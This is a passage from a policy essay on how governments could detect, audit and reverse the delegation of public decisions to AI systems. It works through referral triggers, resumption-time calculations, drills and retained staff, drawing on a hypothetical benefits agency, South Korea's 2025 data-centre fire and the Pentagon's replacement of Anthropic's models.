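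A procurement contract is a more practical trigger than a statute, because most agencies buy their AI systems and each purchase leaves a dated record. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. In a written answer in February 2026, available in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that before a team receives funds for such a tool, it must commit to publishing a record. The policy is not in legislation, and the team only has to promise a record. Still, a guardian could use this funding stage to much greater effect if the treasury released no money until the guardian had received notice.

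Many delegations don't involve a new contract, though. An agency can build a system itself or add agents to a shared platform like the one in the UAE, and a supplier can add new abilities to software that the agency already has. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) describes a related problem, "function creep", in which an organisation adopts a system for one task and then uses it for another. A benefits agency might buy software to sort its post and two years later let it reject incomplete claims. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes limiting each system to specified uses and requiring a new assessment and a new authorisation before anyone repurposes it. This fits with Caputo's point about specific purposes, and it would make a change of use a trigger even when the agency buys nothing.

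A contract's price is a poor guide to its importance. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in Britain, worth a reported £3.35 billion, or about £2.2 million each on average. A medium-sized agency could use a subscription costing a tenth of that average to decide every claim it receives, while a far more expensive contract might cover translation.

A threshold based on the share of cases decided without a human is closer to what the guardian cares about. It covers both purchased systems and those built in-house, and it measures delegation as it happens. But "without a human" is hard to define. If an official's signature is enough to make a decision human, the benefits agency can report a share of zero while its 50 officials approve a million recommendations. The law could instead count a decision as human only if an official examined the evidence and had a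 realistic amount of time to do so, perhaps a quarter of what the task took before automation. That would be about 25 minutes at the benefits agency, where officials have five, so all their decisions would count as automated.

Such a rule would be crude. An official may need only two minutes to confirm that a claimant has reached pension age, and a good tool can make a careful decision faster. The guardian could allow for this by sampling decisions to see how often officials depart from the recommendation and whether they can explain the result. An agency should also have to count cases rather than tasks. Otherwise, it could lower its automated share by adding thousands of appointment reminders that staff send by hand.

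A cut in staff is easier to count, and it directly affects reversibility. The trigger would need to apply to the plan to cut posts, before anyone has left. It should also cover staff losses that happen without redundancies. If a tenth of the remaining caseworkers leave each year and the agency replaces none of them, the original 1,000 fall to about 590 after five years, though nobody has announced a cut. A law could detect this by comparing the number of people trained to decide claims with a fixed starting figure.

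Staff numbers also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as fewer claims or a smaller budget, so the guardian would receive some cases that it could close within a day. These extra cases are tolerable because a trigger only brings a decision to the guardian and does not determine what happens next.

A change in who can switch the system off might go unnoticed under all the other rules. The benefits agency could run its AI system on its own servers for years and then move it to the supplier's, so that only the supplier's engineers could stop it. Its automated share and staff numbers would stay the same, and the move might count as a routine service upgrade under the existing contract. The ability to stop the system could also shrink without any change at the agency, for instance if the tax office and the housing service began to rely on the system's decisions. The agency could still switch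 it off, but doing so would stop their work too.

This trigger relates most directly to ceding control, but it is the hardest for an outsider to observe. It would probably have to require the agency to name the people who can stop the system and to report any change. That requirement would not help if the agency itself hadn't noticed the change.

### Nine small steps

An agency rarely automates everything at once. Gradual change is usually good practice because it lets staff find errors before they affect many people, but it creates a problem for any trigger that is applied to each change separately.

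In this hypothetical example, AI decides 5 per cent of the benefits agency's claims at the start, and the agency raises this to 95 per cent in nine steps of ten points. The table assumes that a caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year and all claims take the same time.

| Step | Share decided by AI | Caseworkers needed | Claims decided per caseworker employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 950 | 1,053 |
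| 1 | 15% | 850 | 1,176 |
| 2 | 25% | 750 | 1,333 |
| 3 | 35% | 650 | 1,538 |
| 4 | 45% | 550 | 1,818 |
| 5 | 55% | 450 | 2,222 |
| 6 | 65% | 350 | 2,857 |
| 7 | 75% | 250 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 85% | 150 | 6,667 |
| 9 | 95% | 50 | 20,000 |

If the law refers only increases of more than 15 points to the guardian, the agency can move from almost no automation to almost complete automation through a series of modest improvements without ever having to report anything. This can happen even if no official planned to avoid the rule.

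A rule that applies when the total passes 50 per cent does better. The fifth step, which takes the share from 45 to 55 per cent, would go to the guardian. But by then the agency needs 400 fewer caseworkers than at the start, and it may already have let them go. The rule also applies only once, so after the guardian approves the fifth step, the agency can take the remaining four without coming back, even though they leave it with just 50 caseworkers. An agency could also avoid scrutiny by stopping at 49 per cent.

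Both weaknesses come from measuring from the wrong starting point. The law could require a referral whenever the share would rise more than 15 points above its level at the last review. Starting from 5 per cent, the agency could take the first step freely, but the second would bring the total rise to 20 points and require a referral. If the guardian approved the increase to 25 per cent, that would become the new baseline. The fourth, sixth and eighth steps would then also need a review, making four in all. The guardian would first see the plan while the agency still needed 850 caseworkers.

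Four reviews of one agency may be too many if the early ones find nothing wrong. The guardian could combine them by reviewing the whole plan up to 95 per cent at the second step, and then require a new referral only if the agency departed from the plan. This would also suit the agency, which would know at the beginning what it had to do to complete the programme. But the guardian would be approving the last steps before anyone knew how the first ones had turned out.

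An agency could also automate one benefit completely, leave nine others alone and report a total of 10 per cent. If each benefit has its own specialists, the agency would lose everyone who understood the automated one. The share should therefore be calculated separately for each function that needs its own specialist knowledge. The guardian should be able to decide where one function ends and the next begins without relying on the agency's organisation chart.

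The last column of the table provides a cruder check that does not depend on how AI is defined. An outsider can divide the number of claims an agency decides each year by its number of caseworkers. A doubling of the original figure of 1,000 would be a reason to ask questions, and here that happens at the fifth step. The same calculation would expose the arrangement in which 50 officials sign everything, since they too would be deciding 20,000 claims each. Simpler forms or better training could raise the figure somewhat, but hardly twentyfold. The check is less sensitive than a rule based on the last review, so it would serve better as a backstop for unreported delegations. It also detects a delegation only after staff have left.

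### What governments know about their own AI

Any trigger based on facts needs somebody to report them, and no office in Britain has a complete count of the AI tools government uses. Murray, the minister, told Parliament in the same February answer that departments were using a growing number of them, but that no single mandatory mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool". Earlier that month, another MP had asked Murray whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government. Murray pointed to the public repository of transparency records, which departments were still filling in stages (separate entry in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026).

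The repository is useful but would not be enough for a guardian. The duty to publish records covers central departments and any of their agencies that deliver services or deal with the public. For other public bodies, publishing is only recommended as good practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, so a local council that automates its housing decisions may not appear. A record that a tool exists also doesn't show what share of cases the tool decides or how many staff have left since it was introduced.

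People affected by these systems often know even less. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. The committee, which drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators but none that co-ordinates the others. It asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Mackenzie-Gray Scott similarly argues that the public does not know which systems are in use or whether officials have repurposed them. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to bring decisions before the guardian.

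The British government has been slow to respond. In June 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, declined to review the law on automated public decisions. He said that a recent Act had just allowed such decisions in more circumstances, with stringent safeguards, and that the government wanted to observe the effects first (Parallel Parliament, *Public Bodies*, 2025). The human rights committee gave the government two months to reply to its report, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

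In April 2026 New Zealand's justice minister asked the Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government. According to the commission's announcement, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use it lawfully and consistently. Mark Hickford, then the commission's president, said agencies can end up identifying legal risks in isolation from each other. He worried about poor practice and about agencies avoiding useful innovation because they are unsure what the law allows. A clear trigger could help with both, since an agency whose plans fell below it would know it could go ahead.

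Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a study led by University of Sydney researchers found many of these statements hard to find or uninformative. The duty's general wording seems to have led to vague statements, so a guardian would do better to have every agency fill in a short form with the same few details: the number of cases, the share decided by AI, the number of staff able to decide cases without it, and the names of the people who can switch it off.

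A small office could handle such forms. If one arrived for each of Britain's 1,500 contracts and took half a day to read, reading them all would take 750 working days, or a year's work for three or four people. Most would need no further attention. To choose the rest, the guardian could borrow from existing methods of sorting systems by risk, such as Canada's impact levels or Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposed grid. The grid sorts tasks by how much they vary from case to case and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Routine tasks with little potential for harm, like confirming an appointment, are the easiest to automate.

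Mackenzie-Gray Scott considers routine tasks with serious consequences the most complicated. AI may perform them so reliably that the people who check its work stop looking for errors. Many benefit claims are of this kind. A guardian should also be interested in them because officials who stop looking for errors may forget how to do the work. The grid would be less help with a system whose errors are harmless but which no one can replace, such as one that routes messages between ministries, because it would rate that system as low-risk. The guardian should therefore sort first by how many people could still do the work, and then by the harm an error might cause.

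The forms would depend on honest and competent reporting, and an agency has little reason to report a delegation if doing so might delay its savings. Fining the agency later would do little, because the money would only move from one public budget to another. Withholding funds would take effect earlier. If the benefits agency could not pay its supplier, or count the £38 million a year in its budget, until it had sent the guardian a completed form, its finance director would have a reason to make sure the form was sent.

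## Auditing whether a delegation can be undone

The form that the benefits agency sends to the guardian shows how many staff can decide claims without the AI system, but not whether they could take over the whole job or how soon. To find out, the guardian would need a reversibility audit, which examines whether people could take back a delegated function, how fast, and at what cost. No government appears to require one for its AI systems, but it could work as follows.

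1. The agency and the auditor agree on a minimum acceptable level of service, such as deciding four claims in five within five weeks.
2. The agency hands over the law that authorises the system, the contract, a sample of exported case files, a list of the software involved and a list of staff who have recently decided claims.
3. The auditor estimates how long the agency would need to restore each part of the work, and which parts have to wait for others.
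4. Staff do some of the work without the AI system in a drill, and the auditor corrects the estimates.
5. The auditor publishes the time and cost of a return to human decisions, together with a verdict.

The best time to audit whether a delegation can be undone is before the agency signs a contract. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that audits and periodic approvals usually come too late, because a system's design has already fixed the important choices, and that governments should use procurement to set limits in advance. A supplier also has more reason to offer good exit terms before it wins the contract.

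### Wrong decisions and permanent arrangements

People often confuse the ability to undo a decision's effects on a person with the ability to undo the delegation itself. If an AI system wrongly refuses a claim, the agency can usually correct the mistake on appeal and pay the arrears. To undo the delegation, the authority would have to return the job of deciding claims to people.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment places the system at one of four levels based on its effects on the person subject to the decision.

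| Level | Likely impact | Usual effects of a decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also covers a system's operating context and the risks in its data, but it still assesses whether the decision can be reversed.

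At the benefits agency, a late payment can make up for most wrong refusals, so the system might well be at level II. The directive lets systems at that level decide without direct human involvement. The agency could then dismiss 950 caseworkers without raising the system's level, since each individual decision would look as easy to correct as before. Software that advises social workers on whether to take a child from its parents would probably be at level IV, because the harm to a family can last for life. But if the social workers still read every file and decide for themselves, their department could stop using the software immediately.

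The directive provides some safeguards. A department that licenses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version of it. For systems with more serious effects, a human must make the final decision, and the department must have continuity plans in case the system is unavailable. However, an official who signs decisions may not be able to make them without the system, and a second server might satisfy the continuity requirement. The required training teaches staff to review, explain and oversee the system, but not to work without it.

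### The six parts of a return

To take its work back, an agency needs the legal power to do so, a way out of the contract, its records, working software, trained staff and politicians willing to go through with it. An audit should examine each of these separately, because an agency that lacks any one of them can't resume the work.

The law matters most when a statute requires the agency to use the system, because Parliament then has to amend the statute before people can decide claims again. The auditor can read the statute in a morning, but has to use the time similar bills took to estimate how long an amendment would take.

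Bank regulation offers a good model for the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for each outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients. It must identify alternatives and document a plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and it must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must require the provider to keep the service running during an adequate transition period.

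A government could copy most of this, but the Act sets no general time limit for an exit, and a bank can comply by planning to switch providers. A guardian concerned with self-government would have to add a requirement that people be able to do the work.

Records are useful only if people can read them. An AI system might store a claim as several thousand numbers and a score, from which a caseworker could not learn why the claimant stopped working. To test whether people can use the records, the auditor can export 200 random files and ask experienced caseworkers to decide the claims from them.

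Software is harder to check because other systems come to depend on it. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one AI model for another is simple. The magazine found that the hardest part is then rewiring everything engineers built around the old model. At the benefits agency, the auditor would need to find every office that automatically receives the system's decisions, including those the agency doesn't know about.

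The list of staff should show when each person last decided a claim without help, because someone who moved to another department six years ago would be of little use as a backup.

Political feasibility is the part an auditor is least qualified to judge. The finance ministry will have spent the £38 million a year in saved salaries elsewhere, and claimants may have become used to getting an answer in minutes. The auditor can at least report how much money a government would have to find and how much slower the service would become, and leave others to predict whether ministers would accept that.

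### Nine months or fifteen

Resumption time runs from the decision to take a function back until people perform it at the minimum acceptable level. It excludes any months ministers spend hesitating before that decision, so it is a lower limit on how long the public would wait.

Suppose the benefits agency would need nine months to get the statute changed, six months to give notice under the contract, three months to export its data and six months to rebuild its staff, a figure that depends on how many trained people it has kept. Suppose also that its old case-handling software still works. If $L$, $C$, $D$ and $S$ stand for the months needed for law, contract, data and staff, and all four tasks start on the same day, the resumption time is the longest of them:

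$$T = \max(L, C, D, S) = \max(9, 6, 3, 6) = 9$$

If the agency has no authority to hire caseworkers until the new statute is in force, the staff have to wait for the law:

$$T = \max(L + S, C, D) = \max(15, 6, 3) = 15$$

The total therefore depends as much on the order of the tasks as on their length.

| How the agency organises the work | Longest chain | Resumption time |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks start at once | Law | 9 months |
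| Hiring waits for the new statute | Law, then staff | 15 months |
| The original statute already allows a return | Contract or staff | 6 months |
| As above, but training waits for the exported files | Data, then staff | 9 months |

Negotiating the contract notice down from six months to one would not shorten the process in the first two cases in the table. A sentence in the original statute allowing the agency to return to human decisions would cut the time from fifteen months to six, and including it from the start would take parliament almost no extra effort.

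Auditors then have to compare the resumption time with how long claimants can go unpaid. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, normally wait five weeks for their first payment, and many take out an advance to cover the wait. Nine months is almost eight times as long as that wait, and fifteen months is thirteen times.

Whether anyone goes unpaid depends on how the return begins. In a planned return, the AI system keeps deciding claims while the new staff train. But if the agency gives notice on the first day of a nine-month return, the supplier can leave after six months, and for the last three the agency will have neither an AI system nor enough caseworkers. The agency should wait three months before giving notice, or insist on a transition period like the one in banking contracts. A planned return also does little for claimants if the agency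 is replacing the system because it makes bad decisions, since the system would keep making them for months.

A sudden loss is much worse. The supplier might go bankrupt, or a court might order the agency to stop using the system at once. About 83,000 new claims arrive each month, and the 50 remaining officials can decide about 4,000 of them by hand. If the recruits start work only at the end, more than 700,000 claims will be waiting after nine months and nearly 1.2 million after fifteen. The restored staff of 1,000 would then decide a million claims a year, as many as arrive, so the backlog would not shrink. Even with 500 extra caseworkers, the agency would need about seventeen months to clear the smaller backlog. The minimum acceptable level should therefore cover the backlog as well as new claims.

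### The verdict and its weaknesses

The audit probably needs only three verdicts. A delegation is reversible if the resumption time is shorter than the interruption people can tolerate. If the resumption time is longer, the delegation is conditionally reversible when the agency has tested a temporary measure to cover the gap. Otherwise it is irreversible in practice, and an authority that went ahead with it would be ceding control. What happens after an unfavorable verdict depends on the guardian's powers.

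The auditor should give separate verdicts for a planned return and a sudden loss. The benefits agency would be conditionally reversible in a planned return, provided the supplier had to stay until the staff were ready, but it would fail in a sudden loss. An emergency rule that kept paying existing claimants at their last rate would help a lot, but it would not help someone who lost a job the week before.

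Some cases will remain unclear even after an audit, and the presumption in favour of keeping the choice open would apply to them. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, the blogger dw2 (2026) similarly proposes an exceptionally high burden of proof for arrangements that are extremely difficult to reverse or escape.

Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, goes further in a proposed constitution for humans and AI systems. It would block any act of government that lacked a rollback path prepared in advance, and reversing a decision could not cost more than the decision itself, adjusted for its scope and speed. Preparing the rollback first is sensible, but the cost rule would work badly here if the auditor compared only the price of reversal with the price of the system. If the agency paid £2 million for its AI system and would need £10 million to recruit and train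 staff, the purchase would fail the test, but the same software at £12 million would pass. Comparing the cost of reversal with the savings would be more useful. With savings of £38 million a year, the agency would save £10 million in a little over three months.

The verdict can mislead even when the auditor is careful. A figure of nine months is less precise than it looks, because one overlooked dependency can add six months to it, as the table shows. The figure also goes out of date as staff leave, so somebody has to repeat the audit.

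A bigger problem is that each audit covers only one agency. Ten agencies might each have an audited resumption time of nine months and all use the same supplier. If that supplier failed, they would compete for the same recruits and trainers, and most of them would take far longer than nine months.

### A fire in Daejeon

A fire in South Korea in September 2025 showed how much a recovery plan can differ from what happens in practice. On the 26th, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the main data centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs IT systems for much of the government. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The official count of affected systems later rose to 709.

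On paper, staff had to restore the most important systems within two hours and those in the next grade within three, under guidelines the government had introduced the year before the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Promised Within 3 Hours... But There Was No Backup*. Three years before the fire, after an outage at the private messaging service KakaoTalk, the government had boasted that it could recover within three hours, according to Financial News (2025).

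The government needed 95 days to restore all 709 systems (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*). Many were less important systems to which the two limits did not apply, so comparing 95 days directly with three hours would be unfair. But officials also misjudged the damage after they had seen it. Three days after the fire, they said they would need up to a month to fully recover the 96 core systems it had hit (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The last three systems, which staff had to move to another centre, came back about two months later than they had estimated.

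The plan failed mainly because the government had never paid for what it required. Only 28 of the 647 systems at the site, or 4.3 per cent, had a backup server ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to figures from a member of parliament in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). A recovery centre in Gongju could store data but not run the services. Officials had first discussed it in 2008, and it had still not opened, partly because of budget shortages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*. A shared drive for civil servants had no external backup, and about 191,000 of them reportedly lost the work files saved there.

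The fire tested whether the government could restore its computers, which is different from returning their work to people. Immigration officers did take over one small task. Travellers could not enter their address in the electronic arrival card, so officers at the entry counters checked and entered it by hand until the service returned, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). This worked because the officers were still at the counters, the task was simple and the outage lasted about three days. A benefits agency that had let its caseworkers go would have none of these advantages.

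### Removing one supplier's models

In 2026 the Pentagon had to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff on 6 March to remove them as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, so the final deadline was 2 September.

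The Pentagon narrowly missed the deadline. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to an Anthropic model only in June (DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move was about 90 per cent complete on classified systems and would be finished by the end of the month. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

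On 11 October, seven months after the order, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, the military system in which Claude had been running, so Sankar had an interest in calling the change painless. In March, though, one official had called the change wasteful and said staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel (Air Force Times, 2026, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*).

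The order did not get as far outside the military. In August a judge barred the administration from enforcing rules aimed at cutting Anthropic off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The next month an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). In early September the commerce secretary indicated that Anthropic and the president were "in tune", while the Pentagon still treated the company as a risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An auditor who allowed nine months for legal changes in a calculation would also have to account for the possibility that the supplier sues.

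Seven months is encouraging for a large organisation that had depended on one model. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and returned only some tasks in Excel to people. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI it takes one person four hours. If those two weeks were ten eight-hour days, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Nobody tested whether the Pentagon could supply the other 3,996 hours without any AI.

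Evidence on Chinese models also suggests that changing supplier takes months. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, described them as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but their foreword uses those terms for older Chinese technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

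They think models are harder to find than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product. A reversibility audit needs the same list, because an agency can't plan to remove a model it doesn't know it has. Downloadable weights make a sudden loss of the model less likely, since a supplier can't switch off a copy that the agency holds, but they don't help people do the work without it.

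### Drills and paperwork

A written plan records what its writers believe, and they often work for the agency that wants to automate. A drill can show that they are wrong, and nobody has to predict what might cause a failure. If the South Korean service had tried in August 2025 to switch any one of the 96 systems later destroyed by fire to its backup server, it would have learned within minutes that the server did not exist.

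A useful drill can be small and inexpensive. The benefits agency could take 1 per cent of one month's claims, about 830, and have ten caseworkers decide them without seeing the AI system's answers. At £40,000 a year each, their wages for the month would come to about £33,000, less than a thousandth of what the agency saves in a year. At the earlier error rates of 5 per cent for caseworkers and 2 per cent for the AI system, letting the caseworkers' decisions take effect would mean about 25 extra mistakes. The agency could avoid these by comparing the two sets of answers and checking every disagreement before it wrote to claimants. It would also learn something about the accuracy of its AI system.

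A drill on that scale would not reveal which other offices depend on the system. To find them, the agency would have to switch the system off for a working day. Around 4,500 claims would arrive, the 50 officials would decide about 230 of them, and the rest would wait until the system came back the next morning. Most claimants would not notice a one-day delay, though the agency should handle urgent claims separately. If the housing service stopped working during the shutdown, the auditor would have found a dependency missing from the plan.

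For some functions, such as sorting emergency calls, switching off the software even briefly for a test would be too dangerous. Staff could instead work alongside the system on copies of real calls. This is safer but gives weaker evidence, because the staff would know that the system was still running.

South Korea also shows why cost objections tend to win until a disaster happens. After the fire, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the ageing Daejeon centre, along with 49 billion won for emergency equipment and a move to private cloud services. Some of that money would have been necessary anyway. But officials had left the Gongju centre unable to run services because other spending seemed more urgent, and a benefits agency will be tempted to cancel its drills for the same reason. A guardian could ask the finance ministry to fund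 the drills from the first year's savings, before anyone has plans for the money.

The other objection is that audits become paperwork. An agency can hire a consultant to write an exit plan, file it, and change the date every year. This risk is serious: South Korea had detailed recovery standards, yet its recovery centre could not run a single service. Requiring more documents would make the problem worse. It would be better for the auditor to choose the day of the drill and the staff who take part, because an agency could otherwise keep a few skilled caseworkers just for inspections. The auditor could also publish a forecast before each drill and the result afterward, so that others could judge whether the audits were reliable.

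The guardian would also have to limit the number of audits. An office that could read 1,500 forms a year could not run 1,500 drills, and most systems would not need one. If hundreds of people still perform a function every day, no drill is needed to show that delegating it is reversible.

Even a well-designed drill does least to check the estimate for rebuilding staff. Ten caseworkers can show that the files are readable and that people still know how to decide a claim, but not whether the agency would find 950 more like them in six months.

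## Keeping enough trained people to take a function back

Retained capacity means the trained people, records, tools and legal powers that an authority keeps so that it can take a function back. The benefits agency would need case files that people can read, an up-to-date manual of the benefit rules, case-handling software that works without AI, and a standing legal power to hire caseworkers and assign them claims. It can keep all of these fairly cheaply, but trained caseworkers cost more, and they leave, retire or forget how to do the work.

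The agency needs some staff who can decide a claim from the evidence without help. It also needs people who can judge whether the AI system is deciding claims well, which takes some knowledge of statistics and software. One person may not have both skills, since a good caseworker may not know how to test a model and a data scientist may never have met a claimant.

### From ten caseworkers to three hundred

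Suppose that in an emergency the agency could get by with 300 caseworkers instead of 1,000. They would decide only the 300,000 most urgent claims a year, while existing claimants went on receiving their last rate. Suppose also that each trained caseworker can train two recruits in six months. The number of caseworkers then triples every six months, so an agency that kept $N_0$ of them would have this many after $n$ rounds of training:

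$$N_n = 3^n N_0$$

The table assumes that the agency stops recruiting at 1,000.

| Caseworkers kept | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 150 | 450 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 810 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agency starts with 100 caseworkers, it reaches its minimum of 300 in six months. If it starts with 10, it has 270 after eighteen months and passes 300 only after the next round, at two years. Rebuilding the staff would then take longer than any other part of the return, and much longer than the nine months needed to change the law. The 50 officials who approve the AI system's recommendations could rebuild the service in a year, but only if they can still decide claims themselves.

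An agency that kept no trained staff would have to find retired caseworkers, borrow staff from another agency or have the AI system teach recruits. This last option might work well in a planned return to human staff. After a sudden loss, the system would not be available to teach, and if the agency was dropping it because it made bad decisions, the recruits might learn to make the same ones.

Tripling every six months is optimistic, since few people could train two others right after finishing their own training. This matters more for the agency with 10 caseworkers, which relies on its newest recruits as trainers in three of its four rounds.

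Reserves also shrink over time. At the earlier rate of loss, a tenth a year without replacement, the 100 caseworkers would fall to 59 after five years, and the return would take twelve months instead of six. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much extra capability an organisation needs to allow for such losses. In their example, the organisation loses 10 per cent of its capability each period and new training has no effect until the fourth, so it must start with $1/0.9^3$, or 1.372, times the capability it requires. An agency that needed the equivalent of 100 trained people throughout such a gap would have to start with about 137. Gan and Gan conclude that an organisation cannot count a promise to retrain people later as a reserve.

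### What American agencies must keep when they use contractors

The closest existing rules cover contractors. In 2011 the US Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued Policy Letter 11-01, which sets out what work civilian agencies should keep in-house and what skills they need to control the rest. Only federal employees may perform "inherently governmental" functions, which include value judgments about people's entitlements. Contractors may perform "critical functions", which an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it, if the agency has "sufficient internal capability".

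To meet that standard, an agency generally needs enough trained employees to understand its own requirements, work out alternatives, manage the contractor and answer for the result. If the contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue critical operations with its own staff, another contractor or both. The letter also tells agencies to give their own employees enough work to build skills and retain knowledge of operations. A benefits agency could do this by reserving some live claims for employees to handle.

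Before awarding a service contract above a certain value, the agency must record in the contract file that it has the necessary capability. If it later finds that it relies too heavily on contractors for a critical function, it should draw up a plan to hire or train people. Managers must review the agency's procedures at least every two years.

Part of the letter fits the 50 officials at the benefits agency well. It rules out contractor work so close to a final decision that it effectively pre-empts the officials' own, and it tells agencies to consider whether lack of time restricts officials' power of approval. Under that test, the agency would find it hard to defend giving its officials five minutes per claim.

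The letter has gaps as a model for AI. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no numbers because what counts as sufficient depends on the agency. An agency could prepare for a contractor's default by lining up another contractor, and an agency that built its own AI system would have no contractor to control.

Compliance has been patchy. *DHS Service Contracts* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined eight Department of Homeland Security contracts that called for closer attention. On six of them, officials did not identify any specific steps they had taken to stop the contractor's role from growing into work reserved for government. The department also had no guidance on how to record and update the number of employees needed for oversight. It accepted a recommendation to list suitable oversight tasks but refused to write guidance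 on staffing because its component agencies already certify that they have enough people. GAO replied that the department does not know how the agencies reach that conclusion.

Eight contracts at one department are a small sample, but other reviews support the same conclusion. GAO had earlier found that guidance at four of five agencies included no process for identifying the risks of using contractors for professional and management support, or for ensuring closer oversight of them. Before the letter existed, *Department of Homeland Security*, a review of nine contracts, found that none of the officials interviewed knew of the rules on enhanced oversight that already applied to them. A guardian should therefore expect little from a general duty to keep "enough" people if the agency certifies its own compliance.

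### The intelligent customer

British nuclear regulation is stricter. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out what inspectors should look for when the operator of a nuclear site uses contractors. The operator must be an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, supervise it, and review and accept the result. This ability is part of a wider "core safety capability", the knowledge, experience and people the operator needs to control nuclear safety at all times.

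The duty has legal force because it rests partly on Condition 36 of the site licence. This requires an operator to maintain adequate staff and money, and to control any organisational change that might affect safety. An operator that wants to cut engineering jobs must therefore assess the consequences first. A guardian would want the benefits agency to do the same before it cut 950 posts.

ONR expects each operator to identify the posts that matter for safety and to look for weak points, such as a task that only one person understands. The operator should also plan for succession and for the loss of a specialised contractor. Inspectors then check that the operator has this capability by asking it to explain how it wrote the specification, why it chose the contractor and how it judged the work. The operator's own staff should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the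 regulator.

The guide does not report how many operators meet this standard. According to the guide, decisions about contractors directly contributed to problems in building the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear power stations, and to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. None of these happened at a British nuclear site, so they show why the rule exists but not how well it works.

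An intelligent customer does not have to be able to do the contractor's detailed analysis itself. That is reasonable when an operator buys reactor physics analysis, but the benefits agency would also need enough staff to decide claims without the AI system. Twenty experts who can tell good decisions from bad might supervise the system very well but could decide only 20,000 claims a year themselves. A rule on retained capacity would have to combine the British test of understanding with a minimum number of people who can do the work.

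### Doctors who went back to working without AI

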